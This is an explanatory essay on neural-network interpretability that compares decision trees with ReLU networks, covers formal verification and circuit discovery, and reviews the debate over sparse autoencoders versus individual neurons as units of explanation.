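### What makes a small tree readable

Each condition is written in terms a loan officer already uses, and the officer can follow the path to each answer. A borrower with one missed payment and debts of 70% gets a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second, and nothing else affects the prediction. The officer can also check or change one part without affecting the rest. Raising the debt limit to 70% changes the answer only for borrowers with fewer than three missed payments and debts between 60% and 70%. In a network, changing one weight can move the boundary in every linear region where the neuron it feeds is on.

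*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) attributes decision trees' reputation for interpretability mainly to their paths. A path in a shallow tree uses only a few features, so people expect it to be a short explanation.

These advantages depend on the features and on the size of the tree or rule list. A tree trained on images of digits might split on whether pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4, which means nothing to a reader. In a list of 200 rules, the last rule applies only when none of the other 199 do, so a reader has to check all of them to know when it applies.

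### Parity of 20 bits

Some simple functions can't be represented by a small decision tree. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise (XOR is parity for two bits). Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every path through a tree for 20 bits must test all 20. Each leaf therefore covers a single input, and the tree needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A set of rules of the form "if these bits have these values, answer 1" needs 524,288 rules, one for each input with an odd number of ones.

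A network can exploit the fact that parity depends only on the sum s = x1 + … + x20. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) gives a construction with a neuron at each whole number where the slope has to change. For 20 bits, 20 neurons are enough:

f = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

As s goes from 0 to 20, f alternates between 0 and 1. The first two terms are the textbook XOR network. The network has 441 parameters: 400 input weights, 20 hidden biases, 20 output weights and an output bias. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) includes a proof that N hidden ReLU neurons are enough for N bits. This network is also much easier to explain than the tree, since one sentence about counting and alternating covers all its parameters.

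The tree fails on parity only because its branches can't rejoin, so the comparison is a little unfair to logic. Branches can rejoin in a decision diagram, which can compute parity by testing one bit at a time and tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For 20 bits, it needs one question for the first bit and two for each later bit, or 39 in all.

Even when a small model exists, training may not find it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that ReLU networks with modest weights can express parities, but focuses on how hard they are to learn. Trees have a similar problem. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) uses parity with noisy labels to show that, under a standard assumption, the time or data needed to learn a tree grows exponentially with its depth.

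If all the features are yes/no questions, a network can copy a decision tree with one hidden neuron per leaf. Each neuron counts how many conditions on its leaf's path hold, then subtracts one less than the number of conditions on the path. ReLU then returns 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. So a small network can compute any function that a small tree can, but copying a small network may take an enormous tree.

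### Redundant conditions in tree paths

Even in a small tree, the path to a prediction can be a misleading explanation. The borrower with one missed payment and debts of 70% reaches "default" through the conditions "fewer than three missed payments" and "debts over 60%", but with debts that high the model predicts default whatever the payment record. Someone who took the whole path as the reason might think that missing few payments had counted against the borrower.

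A better tree can't always avoid redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this with the function that returns 1 if at least one of m features is 1. A tree for this function has to test the features one after another for as long as their values are 0. Whatever the order of the tests, the longest path to the answer 1 therefore has m conditions, although the last one alone would be enough.

Redundant conditions are common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from programs designed to find the best small tree, and found that 55% to 75% of the paths contained at least one redundant condition. In one tree, a path had five conditions, but two were sufficient. In trees for more complex data sets, the redundant features on a path sometimes outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

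A computer can easily remove the unnecessary conditions from a path. The program drops one condition and checks whether the remaining ones still contradict every path that leads to a different answer. If they do, it leaves the condition out. It then tries the next one. Izza and colleagues report that this takes negligible time. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. But a full path is still a true explanation, though longer than necessary, and nobody has a comparably quick and exact way to shorten explanations of a network.

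### Sufficient reasons and minimum changes

The shortened path is an example of a formal explanation, one that comes with a logical guarantee. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define such explanations for any model M that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. For an input x, a set S of positions, together with the values x has there, is a sufficient reason if

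M(y) = M(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S.

The minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to flip to get the other answer:

min { d(x, y) : M(y) ≠ M(x) }

where d(x, y) is the number of positions at which x and y differ. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of 20 features is 1, and all 20 are. Any single feature is then a sufficient reason, but changing the answer takes 20 flips. For the parity of 20 bits it is the other way round. One flip always changes the answer, and the only sufficient reason is the whole input.

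Barceló and colleagues also consider counting completions, which means fixing some of the inputs and counting the ways of filling in the rest that make the model output 1. If all completions are equally likely, dividing this count by the total number of completions gives the probability that the output is 1.

A sufficient reason gives the user more information than a SHAP score, which can be the same for two models that respond to a feature in opposite ways. However, a sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction for every combination of the remaining inputs, including combinations that never occur. It may therefore have to include conditions that are needed only for unrealistic cases.

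### How hard these questions are for each kind of model

Barceló and colleagues propose comparing kinds of models by how hard it is to compute such explanations. They looked at decision diagrams in which no path tests a feature twice (decision trees are a special case), perceptrons, which are linear classifiers with a threshold, and ReLU networks. Their results use five standard classes of difficulty:

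- Polynomial: the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- NP-complete: a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
- coNP-complete: a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly rules out that one exists.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete: probably harder, because even checking a proposed solution means solving a coNP-complete problem.
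- #P-complete: as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem, which is probably harder again.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most k inputs change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
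| How many completions give the answer 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks do worst on every question, though they tie with linear models on counting. Trees beat linear models on one question and lose to them on another.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy in a linear model because each feature has a fixed effect. A program can rank the features by how strongly they support the answer, then add them to the reason in that order until the remaining features together could not change the answer. In a tree, a feature's effect depends on the outcomes of earlier tests, so no such ranking works, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees. Izza and colleagues' quick method finds a reason from which nothing can be dropped, but a different reason may be shorter.

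Counting is easy in a tree, because each leaf covers a known number of inputs. For a linear model, it means counting how many selections of items stay under a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that this difficulty is less serious than the table suggests, because an exact count is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, and a fast approximation exists for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither a fast exact count nor a fast approximation is possible for networks.

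They also found some support for the belief that deeper networks are harder to explain. If another widely held conjecture is true, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six, as long as the weights don't have too many digits. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

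These results measure time relative to the size of the model, so they don't compare a tree and a network that compute the same function. Checking a sufficient reason in the parity tree takes time polynomial in the tree's size, but the tree has a million leaves. Testing the 441-parameter network on every possible input would also take about a million runs. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the questions they chose, and they don't claim that computing time fully defines interpretability.

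### Verifying ReLU networks

To confirm a sufficient reason for a network's answer, a program must show that no values of the other inputs change it. This is a case of verification, which means proving that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that verification is NP-complete, by turning logic puzzles into networks.

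Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. Coding true as 1 and false as 0, a network can compute each clause as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

where a q is either a variable x or, for "not x", the value 1 − x. The result is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

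The proof has a gap, because a network's inputs can be fractions. Katz and colleagues try to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 meets this condition, since both terms are then zero. Requiring the sum to equal ε instead forces x to be exactly 0 or 1. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a repaired proof in 2021, so the result still holds.

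Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which were prototypes for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Checking every combination of neurons being on or off would have meant considering 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases for each network. Instead, their program treats a neuron's input and output as separate quantities that may temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations as it goes. It considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, also notes that separating the cases is often unnecessary.

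The XOR network shows why. We can prove, without considering separate cases, that it answers 0 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 0.2. The sum of the inputs is then at most 0.4, so the second neuron receives at most −0.6 and is always off. The output therefore equals the first neuron's activation, which is at most 0.4 and so below the threshold of 0.5.

A claim about a larger set of inputs takes more work to prove. Suppose we want to show that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Bounding each neuron separately only shows that the output is at most 2, since the first neuron can reach 2 and the second can be 0. We can prove the tighter bound by considering two cases, with the second neuron off or on. If it is off, the output equals the sum of the inputs, which is at most 1. If it is on, the sum is at least 1 and the output is 2 minus the sum, so the output is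 again at most 1.

NP-completeness means that probably no fast method works on every network. But the proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, and a question about a trained network may be much easier, especially if it concerns a small region in which most neurons never switch. Such questions get harder with larger regions and deeper networks, because more neurons can switch and the estimates of their ranges become looser with each layer.

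Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next edition aimed to compare the tools' scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Verifiers are not yet ready for the largest systems. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) call current techniques "limited for state-of-the-art models", although they consider progress rapid.

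Logic-based explainers use verifiers to find sufficient reasons. They start with every input fixed, then free one at a time and use the verifier to check whether the network's answer can change. If it can't, the input stays free; otherwise they fix it again. The method is much the same as the one for tree paths, but for a network each check is a coNP-complete problem. A 784-pixel image takes 784 checks, or fewer if the explainer frees pixels in groups.

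### Finding and verifying circuits

Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its answer on one input. If the circuit has to work on all possible inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow. It also remains if an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable, under all five definitions of approximation they tried.

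A less ambitious search is fast. Suppose we remove a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, so the answer must go wrong at some step. A program can find such a step by testing the network with half the neurons removed and then repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, and at least one of them is essential to it, but the rest may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search programs are suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would help explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary and vary with the programs' settings.

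Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit that looks minimal but isn't. A network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts that compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which equals x2 because equal terms cancel. A circuit made of the first three parts gives the right output, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of x1 leaves a working circuit with one part.

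They also used a verifier to check whether circuits hold up when the input changes slightly. They fed the same input to the full network and to the circuit, and had the verifier prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images. They compared the resulting circuits with circuits that an ordinary search had tested only on sample images. A part is a neuron in the digit network and an image filter in the others:

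| Images | Parts, sampled search | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Parts, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB road signs | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet aircraft images | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every verified circuit held throughout its neighbourhood, but these circuits had up to three extra parts on average. The sampled searches took less than a second, so the guarantee requires much more computing time, even for these small networks. It also applies only near the chosen images, and other circuits may be equally valid.

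These experiments show that useful guarantees are possible for some trained networks, despite the worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues are doubtful that this extends to circuit discovery in general. They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Hadad and colleagues' results don't contradict this view, since their networks were small and most of their circuits were not proved to be the smallest possible.

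### Converting networks into trees and rules

If trees are easier to read and to query, one could train a network and then convert it. An exact conversion always exists for a ReLU classifier. Snyder and Vishwanath derive one by writing ReLU(z) as the larger of 0 and z. For the XOR network, with s = x1 + x2, the output minus its threshold is

max(0, s) − max(0, 2s − 2) − 0.5

The network answers 1 if this is positive. That requires some choice in the first maximum to beat every choice in the second. Choosing 0 never works, because the total is then at most −0.5. Choosing s works if s − 0.5 > 0 and s − (2s − 2) − 0.5 > 0. The classifier is therefore exactly

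s > 0.5 AND s < 1.5

This rule is readable and describes the two boundary lines directly. In general, the result is an OR of ANDs of linear conditions, with more levels for deeper networks. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, half with positive output weights and half with negative ones, gives an OR of 2⁵⁰ alternatives, each with 2⁵⁰ conditions. Snyder and Vishwanath reduce the number by keeping only the on/off patterns that occur on the decision boundary, but their grid search can find those patterns only when there are few inputs.

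Their experiment with digits shows how a successful conversion can help find and fix a network's errors. They trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The intermediate classifiers in the logical version usually picked out individual digits, although the training labels had not distinguished them. One network classified all its training images correctly but only 78% of the test images. Its logical version contained a classifier that had memorised the fours in the training set instead of learning to recognise them. Snyder and Vishwanath trained a replacement for that part alone, which raised test accuracy to 83% and cut the share of test fours misclassified from 45% to 9%.

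Approximate conversion is more practical. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, converted networks that control internet traffic, including one that picks the quality of a streamed video. They recorded the network's decisions and trained a tree to imitate them. When the tree's choices led to situations the network would not have reached, they recorded the network's decisions in those situations and trained the tree again. They gave more weight to situations in which a bad decision does more harm, such as requesting a large piece of video when the player has almost run out. Finally, they pruned the tree, which otherwise had too many branches to read.

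The trees performed within 2% of the original networks. Meng and colleagues also used them to find faults in the video network and to suggest a better design, which improved viewers' quality scores by 5.1% on average. However, a tree can perform about as well as the network while making different decisions, or the same decisions for different reasons. This doesn't matter if the tree replaces the network, as it did in some of their tests, but someone who uses the tree to explain the network can be wrong about any case where the two differ.

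How much fidelity a small tree loses depends on the function. In the video example, the inputs were a few meaningful quantities, such as the network speed and how much video the player had stored. Parity is at the other extreme. If a path leaves any of the 20 bits untested, exactly half the inputs that reach its leaf have odd parity, so the leaf is right half the time. A tree in which 1,000 paths test all 20 bits and the rest test fewer would be right on only 50.05% of inputs.

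### Rudin's case for readable models from the start

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that if an explanation matched a network perfectly, it could replace the network. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. She also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. It predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

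Rudin's argument about fidelity applies well to approximate conversions but is weaker against explanations that answer only one question. For example, the proof that an aircraft network reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away is exactly right about the network but could not replace it. Readable models can also fall short of her ideal. Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in decision trees, including some built by programs that Rudin's own group had developed. Those trees are still far easier to check than a network.

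The evidence on accuracy has become more mixed for tabular data. The 2025 systematic review comparing neural networks with generalised additive models found that neither was consistently better on the most common measures. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features. This broadly supports Rudin, since the additive models, which are readable, often performed about as well.

Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in January 2025 that TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat all earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Its strongest competitors were ensembles of hundreds of trees, which nobody can read either. Choosing a readable model may therefore sacrifice more accuracy now than it did in 2019, but the result doesn't establish how much in any particular case. An analyst can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing their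 accuracy, a step that also follows from the Rashomon argument for simple models.

The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models can't match networks on images and language, and recent results leave little doubt about this. The leading language models of 2026 are all neural networks, and no tree or rule list can hold a conversation or write a program nearly as well. Trees have trouble with such data because a single pixel or token rarely means much without its context, which leaves them no useful named conditions to test.

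Rudin's approach to images keeps the network but changes its design. In 2019 she and her colleagues built a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a certain species, and adds up the similarities. The sum is as easy to follow as a linear model. But ordinary network layers still compute the similarities, so a reader can see that the classifier rated two heads as similar but not which of their properties it compared.

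## Neurons or learned features as the units of explanation

Rudin's bird classifier still contains ordinary layers that nobody has explained. To explain them, researchers first have to decide which parts to describe. A single weight is too small a unit, because its effect depends on the weights around it. Neurons were a suitable unit in the XOR network, where h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 detects when both are on. If the neurons of a large network were like this, a reader could label each one and trace how they feed into one another. In the early 2020s, many researchers gave up on neurons and turned to units that a second network learns. Since October 2026, they have been arguing about whether they gave up too early.

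### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known evidence against using neurons as the units of explanation came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The activation of such a neuron alone doesn't show which of them is in the picture.

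Neurons in language models seemed even harder to label. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two attempts from 2023. In a small model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, an automated project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

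The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent cats, cars and boats. It can give each concept its own pair of activations:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, these point in three directions 120 degrees apart. If a picture contains several of the concepts, their activations add up. To look for one concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number for that concept, adds the two products and applies ReLU:

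| In the picture | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can represent three concepts as long as only one concept is present at a time. With two present, each reading falls to half its proper value, and with all three the activations cancel out. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes such interference as a drawback of encoding more features than a model has dimensions. The interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a tiny network 400 concepts to store and only 30 neurons. When the concepts were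 rare enough, the network stored more than 30 of them, some in the triangular arrangement above.

In the example, the first neuron's activation is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and boats, so no single label fits it, but each of the three directions has a clear meaning. If large networks work this way, anyone interpreting them should look for directions instead of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

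A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It takes a list of activations x from some layer of the original model and computes

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

where E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of biases. Each column of D is a direction, called a feature, and the matching entry of z shows how active that feature is. The list x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to reproduce x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which training makes as small as possible on average:

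‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with more features than the layer has neurons could copy x without learning any features that help explain it.

Suppose D contains the cat direction (1, 0) as well as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce a cat's activations perfectly by setting the first feature to 1, or by setting each of the other two to 0.83. The penalty is λ for the first option and 1.67·λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. The columns of D need a fixed length, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking z. The penalty also encourages combined features, such as the one for "Einstein" that Leask and colleagues found.

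Real dictionaries are much larger. For the model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on lists of 2,304 activations. Earlier teams had found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers, then trained autoencoders on large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody can label so many features by hand, so a language model is given the passages in which a feature is most active and generates a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, these predictions were right about 90% of the time when half the passages activated the feature.

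### Reconstruction error and missed features

A description of the features explains the reconstruction x̂, which differs from the original activation x. Researchers usually report the gap as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. One of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.85 with 160 active features per token.

The remaining 15% can greatly affect the model's performance. In a 2024 post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that a model running on the autoencoder's copy of one layer's activations usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, and their errors may add up. Leo Gao, who had trained autoencoders at OpenAI, largely agreed with this way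 of measuring the damage. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the right conversion from loss to computing power is hard to find.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them, using some directions much more often than others. They then trained four designs of autoencoder with 3,200 features each. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The best design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% while another design found three of the 3,200, so the result depends heavily on both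 the data and the design. Real features are probably less independent than these, and Korznikov and colleagues expect that to make the task harder.

### Plausible features from random networks

If autoencoder features reveal what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should yield worse features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pythia language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the features. The descriptions often scored about as well as those from trained models, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell to about the level of guessing in a control experiment that replaced every token with fresh random noise.

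The cat, car and boat example suggests why. Multiplying its activations by a random table of weights W moves the three directions to W·cat, W·car and W·boat. There are still three directions in two dimensions, and usually only one of them is active, so an autoencoder can find them. Language has this sparse structure before any training, because most words are absent from most sentences. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make activations sparser, but they do not settle which effect matters more.

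However, features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The standard scores did not reflect this difference, because a single-token feature, such as one active on the word *bank*, is easy to describe and to check.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained but made the autoencoder partly random. Throughout training, they forced every column of D to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The scores barely changed:

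| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Columns kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of guesses from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a topic from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might try to change which country the model places Paris in without changing which language it gives for the people there. These columns were not entirely random, since a column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole. When the researchers fixed the columns completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore helps, but the usual tests hardly distinguish a normal dictionary from one whose columns stay close to their random starting points.

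The two teams' results, together with the finding that dictionaries trained from different seeds often share less than half their features, gave researchers reason to look at neurons again. But neither team concludes that autoencoders learn nothing real.

### Circuits of neurons in Llama

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons, called the MLP. In many recent models, a neuron computes its activation a from two weighted sums of the residual stream x, the running list of activations that every layer reads and updates. It then adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers w to the stream:

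a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), contribution = a·w

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can make the activation positive or negative. Because SiLU acts on each neuron separately, the neuron activations can't be rotated without changing the function, whereas the residual stream can. The architecture therefore singles out neurons as units, though this doesn't guarantee that they mean anything to a person.

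Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether neurons make larger circuits than autoencoder features do. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "have" to "has". A fast approximate method ranked the neurons by their influence on that preference. The researchers then kept the top neurons and set all the others to their average activations. With m for the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, they measured

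faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no neurons)) / (m(full model) − m(no neurons))

If the preference is 6 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average and 5.5 with the circuit intact, faithfulness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.9. About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, and removing the same neurons from the full model eliminated nearly all of the preference. Circuits of autoencoder features needed to be about as large.

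Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, which mixes all the neurons' contributions. Circuits built from that output were about 100 times as large. The better ranking method eliminated the rest of the gap.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program found 257 influential neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

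The comparison is about the number of neurons, and a small circuit can still consist of neurons that are hard to interpret. The readable version of the Dallas circuit left out more than 90% of the neurons the program found. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata, who helped to develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argues more broadly that researchers misread the original evidence for polysemantic neurons. He attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He now thinks the famous neuron that responded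 to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary.

The XOR network shows how such a misreading can happen. The neuron h1 responds to x1 alone and to x2 alone because it counts the active inputs. Someone who listed the inputs that activate it without noticing the counting might conclude that it detects two unrelated features.

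Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes many of the odd cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

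Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, because they depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The percentages also depend on what counts as related. A chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a judge who accepts long chains will find few neurons with unrelated jobs. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings in order, as Cammarata did, is better evidence than inventing the chain afterwards, but it doesn't show how long a chain to allow. His 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, since the models, tools and criteria have all changed.

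Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in networks being readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about buying it or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the models Cammarata studied are public, so others can check the claims.

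### Removing weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., Goodfire, November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the neurons in each layer are grouped into experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

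If the original loss were 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. Bushnaq's warning about small-looking increases applies here too. OpenAI researchers published a scaling curve in 2020 in which loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of training compute. On that curve, a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to training with about 44% less compute, though this is only a rough guide because the curve describes much older models. A model could also lose a rare ability with little change in its average loss. If the deletions raised the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

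Tigges and colleagues next asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier parts of the model activate it and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

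AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely matches a specific description. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the neuron's real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that merely fits old examples.

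### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion by another method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at w, the list of numbers that a neuron adds to the residual stream, rather than at the texts that activate the neuron. They translated w into words with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

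A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why the method matters. It activates on a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

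The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron counts as having one meaning because of what it adds, even though a reader who knew only that meaning couldn't predict that a text about password cracking would activate it. The method also relies on the J-lens, so it is best suited to contributions that words can express. A neuron that helps track position in a sentence, for example, might have a precise function that no word describes.

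### Neurons needed per token

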